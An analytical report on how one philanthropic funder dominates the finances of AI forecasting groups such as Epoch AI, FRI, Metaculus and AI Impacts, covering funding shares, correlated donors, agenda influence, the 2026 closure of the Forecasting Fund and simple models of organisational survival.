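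FRI's balance sheet also suggests that it recorded most of the award up front and had received the money by the end of 2023. At that point it held cash and nearly $4 million in securities. It had no grants receivable (promised money counted as income but not yet received) and no deferred revenue (money received but not yet counted as income).

Spreading the $6.3 million award over its three-year term gives $2.1 million a year. On this basis, the funder's share in 2023 was 90% if all of FRI's recorded income that year came from other sources, and almost 100% if the contributions also came from the funder. Both figures are far more realistic than a share of zero for a group that was spending the funder's money.

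Lucido Data's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that FRI's revenue rose to $3.1 million in 2024 and its assets to $5.1 million. The thirteenfold rise in revenue may not reflect an equal rise in support. The funder's known large awards to FRI date from December 2022 and February 2025, so neither obviously accounts for it. The money may have come from other donors or clients, from a late payment under the first award, or from an early payment under the second. These possibilities have different implications for FRI's dependence, and the revenue total is consistent with all of them.

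### Rough shares for FRI, Metaculus and AI Impacts

The funder supplied an estimated share of between about 83% and close to 100% of the $19.7 million that FRI raised from its founding to February 2025, assuming that FRI's only income in 2022 was the funder's award. The lower figure counts only the funder's two large awards, worth $16.4 million, and assumes that none of the income FRI recorded in 2023 and 2024 came from the funder. The higher figure assumes that all of that income did.

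The true share is therefore probably above 80%, although FRI could have had other donors in 2022 or raised more money after February 2025. Checking this would require a list of its donors with amounts and dates, which the tax return does not provide.

Metaculus is harder to assess because it is a company. It doesn't file the public return that American charities do, and it can take money from customers and investors as well as donors. The funder supplied about 95% of the known grants to Metaculus up to August 2022, and has since given it at least $6.3 million more. If sales have grown too, the funder's share of all income could be well below 95%.

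The funder gave AI Impacts $1.5 million, but the group's total income is missing. Some of the early grants went through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose accounts would combine them with money for other work. The funder's share of AI Impacts' income therefore can't be calculated without a separate budget for the group. The grants were so small that one gift of a few hundred thousand dollars from another donor could have changed that share considerably.

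### Indirect and correlated funders

Donor lists can make a group's funding look more diversified than it is, because some donors are regrantors, which raise money from others and then make their own grants. If the main funder supplies part of a regrantor's budget, some of the money the group receives from that regrantor comes indirectly from the main funder.

One way to count indirect funding is to trace the money back a step. Suppose a group gets 60% of its income directly from a foundation and 20% from a regranting body, which gets half of its own money from the same foundation. The foundation's traced share is 60% plus half of 20%, or 70%. This share measures where the money came from, not who decided to fund the group. If the regranting body makes its decisions freely, the group can still apply to two funders that decide independently.

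Of the donors on Epoch's list, Sentinel Bio is the obvious one to check, because it pools other people's money. The Hertz Foundation's *Claire Qureshi, MBA*, a profile of Sentinel's chief executive, calls Sentinel a philanthropic fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In 2024, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* described it as a new fund that would launch soon. Sentinel says it works with philanthropists from Asia, Europe and North America, and that they have no influence over its research or grants.

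Some of those philanthropists could also give through the funder, or could be Moskovitz and Tuna themselves. There is no evidence that they are. If every dollar Epoch received from Sentinel Bio came from the funder, the funder's share of Epoch's listed gifts would rise only from 95.6% to 95.9%.

Donors who share no money can still be linked by a common adviser. If that adviser loses faith in a group, several donors may stop funding it at the same time. Coefficient Giving advises private donors, and so do other organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* describes a case in which an outside donor gave $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on Sentinel Bio's advice.

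*Correlated funders* are funders that are likely to give or withdraw together because they share money, advisers or beliefs. When the link is close, the simplest correction is to count them as one. For example, a group with five donors who each provide 20% of its funding has an index of 0.2. If three of them always follow the same adviser, they count as one funder providing 60%, and the index rises to 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. The effective number of funders falls from five to about 2.3.

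Shared beliefs are usually a looser link. Two donors who both worry about AI risk might agree about a group's value, or they might disagree about its staff or methods. If every pair of donors has the same correlation *r*, where 0 means that their decisions are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together, the index can be adjusted like this:

$$H_{adj} = H + r(1 - H)$$

With five equal donors and a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, the adjusted index is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6, which is equivalent to only 1.7 independent donors. Nobody has good data on *r* for AI forecasting, so any particular value is a guess. The formula still shows how quickly the effective number of donors can fall if they think alike, even when the list is long.

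The correction changes little for Epoch, because its index is already close to 1. Correlation matters more among the donors who might replace the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, its main source of money, together account for $1.25 million, more than half of what Epoch has itemised from other donors, so Epoch's funding from those donors is also concentrated in one person.

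### Does the funder pay for most AI forecasting?

A high share of funding from the funder among these four groups can't establish that it pays for most AI forecasting. The groups are not a random sample, since they are of interest here partly because the funder supports them.

The funder has given the four organisations about $77.8 million since 2016, or $55.1 million without October's grant to Epoch. It has paid for most of the field only if everyone else spent less than that over the same period. Identified gifts from others to Epoch and Metaculus, plus all of FRI's recorded income for 2023 and 2024, total about $6 million. Whether the funder has paid for most of the field therefore depends on contracts and on organisations outside the four.

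Some of those organisations are substantial. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is a publicly funded government body. The AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI, is a Stanford University project. Two others are nonprofits: METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities. Both need donors, who could include the funder or people it advises, so their budgets can't be counted under "everyone else" until their sources of funding have been checked.

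Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as forecasting. Epoch qualifies largely because it measures AI progress, and by that standard much of the AI Security Institute's testing should count too. A national institute could plausibly spend more than $55 million on such work in a few years, which would make the claim false. Counting only explicit predictions would exclude most of the institute's work, but also much of Epoch's.

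"AI forecasting" can mean forecasting the future of AI or using AI to make forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* records a $610,000 grant in September 2024 to Mantic, a company that builds AI systems to make forecasts, which can be about elections or wars. Counting such grants would increase the funder's total without showing that it pays for more research on the future of AI.

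The funder has probably paid for most of the work of Epoch and FRI, and it has supplied most of the known grants to Metaculus. Its share of the whole field's funding is unknown, and may well be less than half if the field is defined broadly. The funder doesn't fund METR, the AI Index or Britain's technology department, but all three have worked with Epoch, so some of what they know about AI comes from a group that the funder largely pays for.

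## How a dominant funder shapes the questions that get studied

A funder that pays most of a group's bills can affect what the group studies even without giving it instructions. It decides which groups have the money to exist (selection). It can ask for particular work (commissioning), and groups may propose whatever they expect it to fund (anticipation). Questions it rejects or never thinks of go unstudied if no other donor funds them (omission).

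Detecting selection requires comparing the groups that got money with those that applied and did not. If the funder rejected good proposals on how AI affects wages and accepted equally good ones on human extinction, it would have steered the field even if every group it supported chose its own work freely. Funders rarely publish their rejections, so outsiders usually see only the groups that got money. FRI is the clearest visible example of selection. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* records a grant of $275,000 in October 2021 for Tetlock's team to plan a possible large tournament on how to get accurate forecasts about the distant future. FRI began the next year, so the funder had picked the people and the general subject before the organisation existed.

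Commissioning is easier to document because it leaves contracts, grant descriptions and public calls for proposals. Anticipation mostly happens in private. Good evidence of it would be an applicant dropping a draft after talking to a grantmaker, or a group changing topics soon after the funder announced a new priority. Establishing an omission requires evidence that a question was worth studying, that a capable group wanted to study it, and that nobody funded it. The absence of a project proves little by itself, since bad ideas often go unstudied too.

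### What the funder has asked for

Open Philanthropy's instructions have varied in detail. For Hypermind's AI tournament with Metaculus, it listed four themes: hardware, performance on benchmarks, research trends and economic impact. It described the purpose of Epoch's $188,558 grant only as "worldview investigations" related to AI, wording that resembles the name of the AI Worldviews Contest it ran the same year. Open Philanthropy probably set the general subject and Epoch the actual questions, though they may have agreed on something more detailed in private.

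The funder also gave FRI $150,000 for a project on a much narrower question, the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The project grew out of FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and experienced forecasters debated how likely various catastrophes were and disagreed sharply about AI. To find out what lay behind the disagreement, FRI recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*.

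In late 2023 Open Philanthropy published two calls for proposals on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. One of them, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, invited any research that might show what these systems would do in the world over the next few years. It suggested productivity trials, opinion polls, interviews with companies, economic indicators and expert forecasts. It cited the AI Impacts survey and FRI's tournament as examples for the forecasts to follow.

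That call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, including one for "a forthcoming experts panel". The panel is almost certainly FRI's panel of AI experts, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $1,071,000 over two years. It forecasts AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts "and other topics", so the funder and FRI settled the broad areas and left a lot of freedom in choosing individual questions.

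It is hard to say whether Open Philanthropy or FRI set that agenda. Cotra drafted most of the call, with help from Davidson and others, but Open Philanthropy also thanked Ezra Karger for discussions that helped shape it. Karger is FRI's research director, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. So FRI had some influence on a call that presented its own tournament as a model, and it then apparently won more than half of the money. This is some evidence that influence ran both ways, although other applicants might reasonably have found the arrangement unfair.

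(The panel grant also fills part of a gap in FRI's accounts. If FRI recorded all of it in 2024, it explains about a third of that year's $3.1 million in revenue, and the funder's share of FRI's income up to February 2025 was at least 89%, not 83%.)

The other 2023 call was far more specific. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or running programs. The benchmarks were meant to help people judge when agents might replace many workers, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research. Staff ruled out tests of a model's values or fairness, projects that put AI to beneficial use, and broad forecasting studies like FRI's tournament. They awarded $25 million, more than twelve times as much as they gave through the open call.

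Metaculus received $532,400 from this budget for contests between language models and people. Two other forecasting groups won grants in the same way. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* records $606,600 for a test of how well models predict geopolitical events, and Open Philanthropy gave FRI $100,000 for its benchmark with Steinhardt's lab. The three grants total $1.24 million, about 5% of the budget. The funder had asked what AI agents can do, and three forecasting groups proposed testing whether those agents can forecast. That could be a mild form of anticipation, in which applicants fit their existing speciality to the funder's question.

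FRI had also influenced the question itself. Its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the funder told FRI the 2022 tournament partly inspired the benchmark call. Participants had expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did not explain why they disagreed about AI's effects. The funder's staff also cited the tournament when they explained why they wanted new benchmarks.

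The most recent funding call was Coefficient Giving's *AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning*, which closed in February 2026. Tereick and Prieto, its main authors, planned to award $8–10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. They later expected to fund fewer projects because the Forecasting Fund was closing. They wanted to fund AI systems that produce forecasts or help people use them, as well as tools and tests for sound reasoning more generally. They were mainly interested in forecasts that need human-style judgment, and much less in fields such as weather, where forecasts rely mostly on statistical models and large datasets.

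The funder was fairly flexible about subject matter. It gave an advantage to work on catastrophic risks but expected most successful projects to have no direct link to them. It also thought some of the best projects might come from people who disagreed with it about how likely or urgent those risks were. An applicant who read the call closely would have had little reason to pretend to share the funder's concerns.

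The procedure gave applicants more reason to guess what the funder wanted. Most rejected applicants would get no feedback. Those who advanced would develop their proposals in conversation with a grant investigator, and the public would never see what changed. Anyone proposing another test of forecasting accuracy also had to make a strong case that it improved on existing ones, including FRI's ForecastBench and Metaculus's benchmark, so earlier grantees had in effect set the standard for new applicants. Coefficient Giving thanked Karger and Rosenberg for their suggestions on this call as well.

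### Why FRI works mostly on AI

In an online argument about whether forecasting deserves charitable money, Rosenberg said that most of FRI's funding has gone to AI-focused forecasting or to automating forecasting research. A critic had complained that his defence of the field was nearly empty without AI, and Rosenberg agreed that people should judge FRI mostly on its AI work. He had already said that he entered the field because many people were making "very intense claims" about AI and he wanted to examine them rigorously. He did not describe pressure from a funder.

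A chief executive could say all this sincerely and still lead a group that the funder's money had pulled towards AI. Tetlock's plans before he had that money are a useful comparison. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, the funder contacted him after he advertised a project on Twitter in December 2015. In March 2016 it gave him $500,000 for any of his work on forecasting. One of his plans was for "Adversarial Collaboration Tournaments", in which experts on both sides of a polarised issue, such as the Affordable Care Act (the American health-care law), would write forecasting questions about it and answer them.

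Seven years later, FRI applied a similar method to AI risk. The method was Tetlock's own, but the subject had changed from health care to something the funder cared about a great deal, which looks like the funder's influence. However, AI changed so much between 2016 and 2023 that a group devoted to forecasting important events would probably have turned to it anyway.

Others were also interested in Tetlock's work on catastrophes. *Professor Philip Tetlock's forecasting research*, published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes research on early warning signs of disasters from pathogens, nuclear weapons, extreme climate change and AI. Founders Pledge has ties to the same effective altruism circles as the funder, so its interest is only weak evidence that an unconnected donor would have wanted the same work. Rosenberg's statement shows what FRI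 does, and the history makes both explanations plausible.

### The argument from influence and the main reply

The general argument that a dominant funder distorts a group's agenda goes like this:

1. The group gets most of its money from one funder.
2. It could not easily replace that money.
3. The funder has views about which questions matter, and the group knows what they are.
4. A group that wants another grant will choose those questions over others that it would have preferred.

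If all four premises are true, the group's agenda differs from the one it would have chosen with secure money of its own. The first premise holds for large gifts to Epoch and very probably for FRI's income. It is less certain for Metaculus and AI Impacts. The second is fairly safe, since no other donor of similar size has appeared. The funder's public calls establish most of the third. Nearly all the doubt is about the fourth, because it depends on what a group would have done in different circumstances.

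The main reply is that the funder and the group may simply share interests. People who start an organisation to forecast AI think that AI matters, and so does the funder that supports them. They would agree on many questions without any pressure, so their agreement is poor evidence of pressure. Suppose a group under pressure would study the funder's favourite questions 95% of the time, and a group that merely shared the funder's interests would do so 90% of the time. Seeing a group study one of those questions would then multiply the odds that it is under pressure by 95/90, or about 1.06, which would raise a 50% probability to just over 51%.

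This is a good reply to the fourth premise, but it does not address selection. A funder can narrow what the field studies without pressing anyone, by supporting only people who already agree with it. The range of views at Epoch AI is some evidence against a very strict filter. Epoch says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for society. One co-founder left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that creates data to help AI automate work.

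### What Epoch does with unrestricted money

If Epoch studied the funder's questions only because grants required it to, it should turn to other subjects when it had general support, which it could spend as it liked. Its work should stay much the same if it shared the funder's interests.

Epoch is a good group to test because only about $3.6 million of the $47.8 million it lists from the funder has a stated purpose. FRI is less suitable because, although its second large award is titled "general support", Open Philanthropy described that money in terms of research on existential risk and its early warning signals.

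Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025 and spent $5 million. By Epoch's own dates, the funder gave $8.57 million that year, or 83% of the total, and only $70,000 of it was for a specific project. (If the disputed $4.1 million grant had also arrived in 2025 as a separate award, the funder's gifts alone would have exceeded everything Epoch says it raised. Either Epoch's date of 2024 is right or that grant is part of the $8.5 million.)

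During the year, Epoch began tracking large data centres with satellite images and permits, and combined scores from many benchmarks into a single index of AI capabilities. It also built a model of how automation could affect the whole economy, and published 38 short data analyses and 40 issues of a newsletter, on subjects including how much energy ChatGPT uses. Much of this continues work that Epoch's founders did as volunteers before the funder gave them anything, which suggests that they already shared the funder's interests rather than that the funding changed what they studied.

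AI companies set more of Epoch's specific tasks that year than the funder did. OpenAI commissioned the hardest set of FrontierMath problems. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030 and research on how to compare benchmarks, which Epoch used to develop its index. These companies paid Epoch far less than the funder gave, but they were paying for particular pieces of work.

Epoch clearly chose to track data centres before it received money for that purpose. It launched its tracker in 2025. In January 2026 it told donors that larger gifts would let it expand satellite tracking to China and other countries, and in March the funder gave it $2.74 million for a public tracker.

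It is difficult to tell from the funder's 2023 open call whether the funder influenced Epoch's choice of data or the reverse. In the call, the funder's staff said they would like someone to collect figures on data-centre construction, AI chip production and AI product revenues. Epoch has since published data on data centres and chip sales and is expanding its data on AI companies. But the staff also cited Epoch's existing databases as an example of what they wanted, so they may only have listed the natural next steps for a group like Epoch.

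A more basic problem with the test is that a group with general support, though free of a grant's conditions, may still want the next grant. Epoch AI knows that its current work is useful to the funder because Muehlhauser, who now directs the funder's AI governance work, told Epoch that its reports were a frequent source of figures for an updated analysis of AI timelines. Cotra and Davidson, who did timelines research for the funder, also held two of the four seats on Epoch's board in January 2026. They may be there because they know the subject well, but the funder's way of thinking can still influence Epoch's strategy through them, whatever the terms of any grant.

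Epoch's use of unrestricted money is therefore good evidence that the funder doesn't set its agenda by commissioning work, but much weaker evidence that Epoch doesn't choose questions by anticipating what the funder wants. The October 2026 grant of $22.7 million allows a better test. At 2025 spending, it would last about four and a half years, though Epoch is growing and will probably spend it faster. If Epoch has been avoiding questions to please the funder, it should be most willing to take them up soon after the award and become more cautious as renewal approaches. For now, shared interest seems the more likely explanation for most of what Epoch studies.

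### Questions that may have gone without money

Although Open Philanthropy is especially concerned with catastrophes, it also funds other kinds of forecasting. It lists a grant to the University of Pennsylvania for research on geopolitical forecasting, and the FutureSearch benchmark also deals with geopolitics. Metaculus received $11.25 million for a platform that covers world events generally, about eighteen times as much as it received for its two AI tournaments. Open Philanthropy justified the largest of the platform grants partly by its value for reducing extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, but a better website also benefits people who use Metaculus to forecast elections.

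Critics also complain that the funder paid for research and platforms but not for helping decision-makers use forecasts. A forecaster from the Swift Centre, which does this kind of work, says in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that it "was just never funded". This is an overstatement, since Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 for the Swift Centre to run forecasting workshops for British policymakers. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* makes the more defensible complaint that tens of millions went to research and platforms while applied work struggled to get its funding renewed. The workshop grant is less than 2% of what the funder gave for Metaculus's platform. This imbalance is surprising for a program whose main stated aim was to improve high-stakes decisions, although the critics are among those likely to receive any additional money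 for applied work.

The benchmark call excluded research on fairness and on beneficial uses of AI, but this doesn't show that such research went unfunded. The call covered one kind of project, and many other institutions support these large subjects.

Outside audits of the funder's own forecasts are a more plausible omission. Its staff have recorded predictions about grants since at least 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that Tetlock's project would turn at least five additional vague predictions by pundits into numerical ones by the end of that year. FRI has the skills to check many such forecasts, and Open Philanthropy paid it $60,000 to analyse accuracy in large forecasting competitions. None of the grants discussed here paid for a similar study of the funder's record.

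Someone may already have audited the funder's predictions without publishing the results. FRI has done commissioned research for the funder's grantmaking, and the details are not public. The funder also had its own forecasting staff who could score its predictions, and it paid outsiders to challenge its views on AI in the 2023 contest. An independent audit would still be useful, because a group that depends on the funder is badly placed to propose one.

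The best-documented gaps are three studies that Epoch AI said in January 2026 it was ready to begin if it found a funder. They would cover whether the cost of running AI models will keep falling, whether training data will run short, and how AI use is spreading across countries and kinds of work. Each would take about three months. The funder had asked for polls on AI use in 2023, so it is unlikely to have objected to the third study. Epoch had just raised twice its annual spending, mostly in unrestricted money, so it could probably have paid for at least one of the studies if it had not preferred to keep the money for other plans.

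## What happens to a group when the funder changes course

Epoch could leave those studies waiting because the funder kept renewing its support. Groups that drew on the separate forecasting budget lost the assurance of renewal in early 2026, when Coefficient Giving closed that budget about two years after creating it.

### How the Forecasting Fund closed

The fund's last large project was its call for AI tools that forecast or support sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving announced the call in its newsletter of 19 December 2025 and accepted proposals until 6 February 2026. On 25 February its staff added a notice to the *Request for Proposals*, announcing that they were winding down the Forecasting Fund. They would still evaluate the proposals they had received but expected to fund fewer projects than they had announced.

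The staff aimed to answer each proposal within six to eight weeks, so someone who applied on the last day could expect a decision between 20 March and 3 April. The fund became inactive on 30 March. The decision to close it probably came in January or February, since staff are unlikely to have invited proposals for up to $10 million if they expected the fund to close. If so, the grantmakers would have had only weeks of warning, and applicants would have had less than that.

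Coefficient Giving promised to continue "key forecasting grants" through other funds, but did not define the term or name an amount. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a funding notice that a University of Washington research centre posted on 19 March, still listed forecasting among the subjects of the funder's call for courses, fellowships and conferences, but the centre may have copied older wording.

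The field's loss is hard to estimate. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. FRI's $10.08 million award from February 2025 probably accounts for almost two-thirds of that, which leaves about $5.8 million for everyone else. The post welcomed the closure but still predicted that the funder would make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. A $5 million total would be a cut of more than two-thirds from 2025, but close to normal for a year without a very large award to FRI.

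### Why the funder may have closed it

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice, but a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published on 12 March, between the notice and the closure, Alexander Berger wrote that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026 and that Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Later that year Coefficient Giving reported that a call for projects on careers had attracted so many good applications that staff funded far more than planned, about $13 million for 28 organisations.

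A shortage of staff is a more plausible explanation. Berger described grantmakers' time as scarce, and the funder's recruiters agree in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They say that when they hire one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The forecasting program started with two full-time employees. If each of them could direct more money in AI safety, or put it to better use there, closing the program would make sense even to someone who thought well of forecasting.

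The funder may also have wanted forecasting grants to compete directly with other AI grants. One commenter on the closure expected this to improve the forecasting grants, because staff would now judge them by the criteria of the fund that paid for them. Another participant in the debate argued that FRI's work belonged under AI safety and should have to meet the higher standard there. Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, agreed that the comparison with other AI grants was broadly right. He wanted "AI measurement" to have its own place alongside research on governance and technical safety.

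Low regard for the research fits the evidence less well as an explanation. In his letter, Berger cites Epoch's index of AI capabilities as a sign that progress was not slowing. He also cites FRI's finding that AI models had reached benchmark scores much faster than most superforecasters and experts had predicted. The letter came two weeks after his staff announced the end of the fund that paid for FRI's work. Someone in his position might conclude from the finding that measuring AI is a better use of money than asking people to predict it, which would favour Epoch over FRI. Berger doesn't draw that conclusion in the letter, and it is only a guess that anyone at Coefficient Giving did.

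The last call predicted that AI systems would soon match or beat the best human forecasters. That could weaken the case for paying for human panels and platforms, but the call presented it as a reason to spend more on forecasting, because cheap forecasts could inform many more decisions.

### The dispute over whether forecasting deserves the money

The critic who welcomed the closure had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, for about a year. He had kept a draft of his post for three years but published it after the fund closed, so the post can't have caused the closure. He argued that donors in and around effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and that after that much money, people should be able to point to decisions that went better because of a forecast. He compared forecasting with campaigns that moved hundreds of millions of hens out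 of cages, and with a malaria charity he credited with saving about 200,000 lives.

His argument also depends on the idea of hits-based giving, which means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes. He thought this could justify the early forecasting grants, but that a donor who gives this way has to stop when no such successes arrive. He thought the funding continued for cultural reasons, because people in this movement enjoy forecasting as a game and it lets them feel useful.

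The $100 million is a rough total that the critic said he had added up from the funder's spreadsheets. The Swift Centre disputed his claim that it had received millions, saying that most of its income came from organisations that paid for its forecasts. Another commenter estimated that donors concerned with AI and the long-term future spent perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, but only by counting projects such as METR, which many people would call AI evaluation. The funder's forecasting page listed $44 million. The critic's figure could still be about right once other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold are included, but nobody in the debate showed the calculation.

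Rosenberg agreed with some of this in his *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He wrote that FRI's impact had been far from what he had long hoped for, and that he was unsure whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future. He had been underwhelmed by how accurately experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress. He also thought forecasts needed to be accompanied by detailed written research, which often didn't exist.

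But he said FRI's work had produced results. It had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards they need as their models become more capable, he said, and FRI had advised senior American national security officials. Most of the details were confidential. The public evidence is mainly FRI's influence on the funder's benchmark call and citations in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and newspapers. The citations show that people read FRI's work, but not that it changed their decisions.

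Rosenberg later said that FRI had shown its case studies mainly to its funders and let them judge the value. The critic offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the case studies himself. He also asked FRI to estimate what each changed decision was worth and how much more likely FRI had made the change. By that method, if FRI's advice made a $100 million improvement five percentage points more likely, the advice would be worth $5 million, about half of FRI's latest grant. Such estimates are easy to inflate, but they would let outsiders see which assumptions matter.

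Clear evidence of influence would not show that the influence was good. One reader thought it absurd that superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI as low as 1%. (Their median estimate was actually 0.38% by 2100.) He thought FRI could have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

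Speaking for himself rather than his employer, a superforecaster who works at Founders Pledge took a position between the two. He thought the evidence did not justify the level of enthusiasm for forecasting, but that too little time had passed to call it a failure. He would not pay for further gains in precision, since he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. He saw more value in getting institutions to adopt the habits that forecasting requires, such as stating disagreements precisely and breaking a question into parts. His organisation had recently paid a security think tank to start doing this.

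The critic has a good case that the public evidence is thin, but a weaker one that forecasting achieved little, because much of the relevant evidence is private. That privacy also makes FRI more dependent on the funder. A new donor can't easily check FRI's best examples, so it may look at what the existing funder does instead. If that funder closes its forecasting fund without giving a reason, other donors may assume it saw the private evidence and was unimpressed. FRI would then lose their money even if the real reason was staffing.

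### What followed for each group

FRI's three-year award began in February 2025, so it had nearly two years left when the fund closed. In the debate that followed, Rosenberg said FRI was still working on its expert panel and planned to publish research on AI and cybersecurity. One commenter also thought AI companies were paying FRI for forecasts to help plan their safety measures. If so, FRI has some income from outside philanthropy, but it comes from companies whose products it makes forecasts about. The closure is more likely to hurt FRI around the end of 2027, when it will need a renewal from a fund with many other AI projects to choose from.

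**Metaculus** was more exposed. The funder's known grants for its platform had already halved between 2022 and 2024. The critic wrote that Metaculus was still receiving millions a year. Any platform grant it received in 2025 must have come out of the roughly $5.8 million the fund had left after paying FRI. Even the commenter from the Swift Centre, who defended forecasting, thought that maintaining platforms like Metaculus deserved hundreds of thousands of dollars, not millions.

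The closure also makes Metaculus's general platform harder to fund, since Navigating Transformative AI has little reason to pay for questions about elections. Metaculus might do more work on AI to keep its grants, or look for sponsors in other fields. A commenter's appeal to support its first tournament on animal welfare suggests it had some interest in finding such sponsors.

The end of an ordinary grant can harm a group as much as a change in the funder's strategy, though it attracts much less attention. AI Impacts was short of money long before 2026. From December 2016 until its grant of June 2022, it received $182,000 from the funder, or about $33,000 a year. That is less than one researcher's salary, so the group must have been very small, had other donors, or both. A $620,000 award in 2023 raised support to $310,000 a year, but only for two years. It would have run out in 2025, so the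 closure of the Forecasting Fund was probably not the main threat to AI Impacts.

**Epoch** did better than before. Epoch AI lists $26.1 million in grants from Coefficient Giving for 2026, starting in the month the Forecasting Fund closed. That total, most of it from October, is about 1.6 times what the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave to all its grantees in 2025. The funder's recruiters wrote that staff pay special attention to scaling up the best-performing grantees, and the October grant looks like an example. It came despite Berger's warning in March that AI giving might not grow much in 2026.

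The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a smaller group that makes software for estimates and probabilities, announced in 2026 that it would maintain its main programs but stop developing new ones. Its founder had received an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and decided he could do more good there. He also mentioned tight computing budgets and his growing belief that advanced AI might arrive soon.

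QURI's founder said that fundraising had been hard even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year. Two large funders, the FTX Future Fund and then Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had taken an interest in its field, but "both closed fairly quickly". QURI did not depend on either alone, because it also had money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute, individual donors and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, often for AI safety.

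The Long-Term Future Fund is also closing. One of its managers explains in *Closing the LTFF* that other grantmakers now do much of what it was set up to do. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a successor that will support forecasting but will mainly fund technical AI safety and governance. So two of QURI's funders closed the relevant fund at around the same time. Their reasons may have been unrelated, but both moved towards AI safety, as correlated funders would.

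QURI had more varied funding than Epoch but ended with no full-time staff, so its history gives little reason to think that having many small donors protects a group. However, its founder chose to leave, and a group run mainly by one person is fragile whoever funds it.

### Runway

A group's *runway* is how long it can operate on its reserves and committed grants if no new money comes:

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{reserves} + \text{committed grants not yet received}}{\text{annual spending}}$$

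FRI spent $1.44 million in 2023 and ended the year with net assets of $4.15 million, enough to last about 2.9 years at that rate without new income. If it doubled its spending, the money would last 1.4 years. Growth is a common reason that well-funded groups become vulnerable, because each new employee makes the money run out sooner.

Cutting costs can lengthen a group's runway, so a long runway can mean that the group is secure or that it has nearly stopped working. QURI has enough committed money to pay for servers, software updates and bookkeeping for at least four years, but only because it no longer pays full-time staff. That money will keep its programs running after its research ends.

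### The odds of surviving on one funder or three

A simple model helps to show when additional funders make a group safer. Suppose a group has a single funder that renews its grant each year with a probability of 0.9, and that the group closes if it refuses. Its chance of lasting five years is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. Now suppose three funders each pay a third of the budget and decide independently, also with a 0.9 chance of renewing. The group can manage for a year with two of them, and it always replaces a lost funder before the next round of decisions. It survives any given year if all three renew or exactly two do:

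$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Over five years its chance is 0.972⁵, or about 87%. The risk of closing falls from 41% to 13%.

Correlation between the funders' decisions reduces this gain. Suppose that each year the three funders act as one with probability *r*, because they follow the same adviser or react to the same event, and otherwise decide independently. The group's chance of surviving a year is then 0.972 − 0.072*r*. In this model *r* is also the correlation between any two funders' decisions.

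| Correlation between funders (*r*) | Chance of surviving one year | Chance of surviving five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 95.4% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 91.8% | 65% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 59% |

If three funders' decisions are perfectly correlated, a group is no safer with all three than with one. At a correlation of 0.5, which is not an extreme assumption for donors who share advisers and beliefs about AI, a bit less than half of the advantage of having three funders remains after five years.

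The assumption that the group can replace lost funders matters even more. Without replacements, the group lasts five years only if at least two of the original three funders keep renewing throughout. The chance of that is 63%, barely higher than with one funder. These groups would find it difficult to replace a funder.

Having several funders can even increase the risk. If the group needs all three to cover fixed costs, such as salaries it can't cut, it closes if it loses any one of them, and its chance of surviving five years drops to 21%. A group that adds donors but expands its budget to match may therefore gain no security.

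The 0.9 renewal rate is assumed, not estimated from data. The funder has renewed its support for all four groups at least once, but rejected renewals rarely become public. Assuming annual decisions is pessimistic, because a group that has just received a three-year grant faces only one renewal in the next five years. At the same renewal rate, its chance of lasting those five years is 90%. For a single-funder group, longer grants can help about as much as adding two funders.

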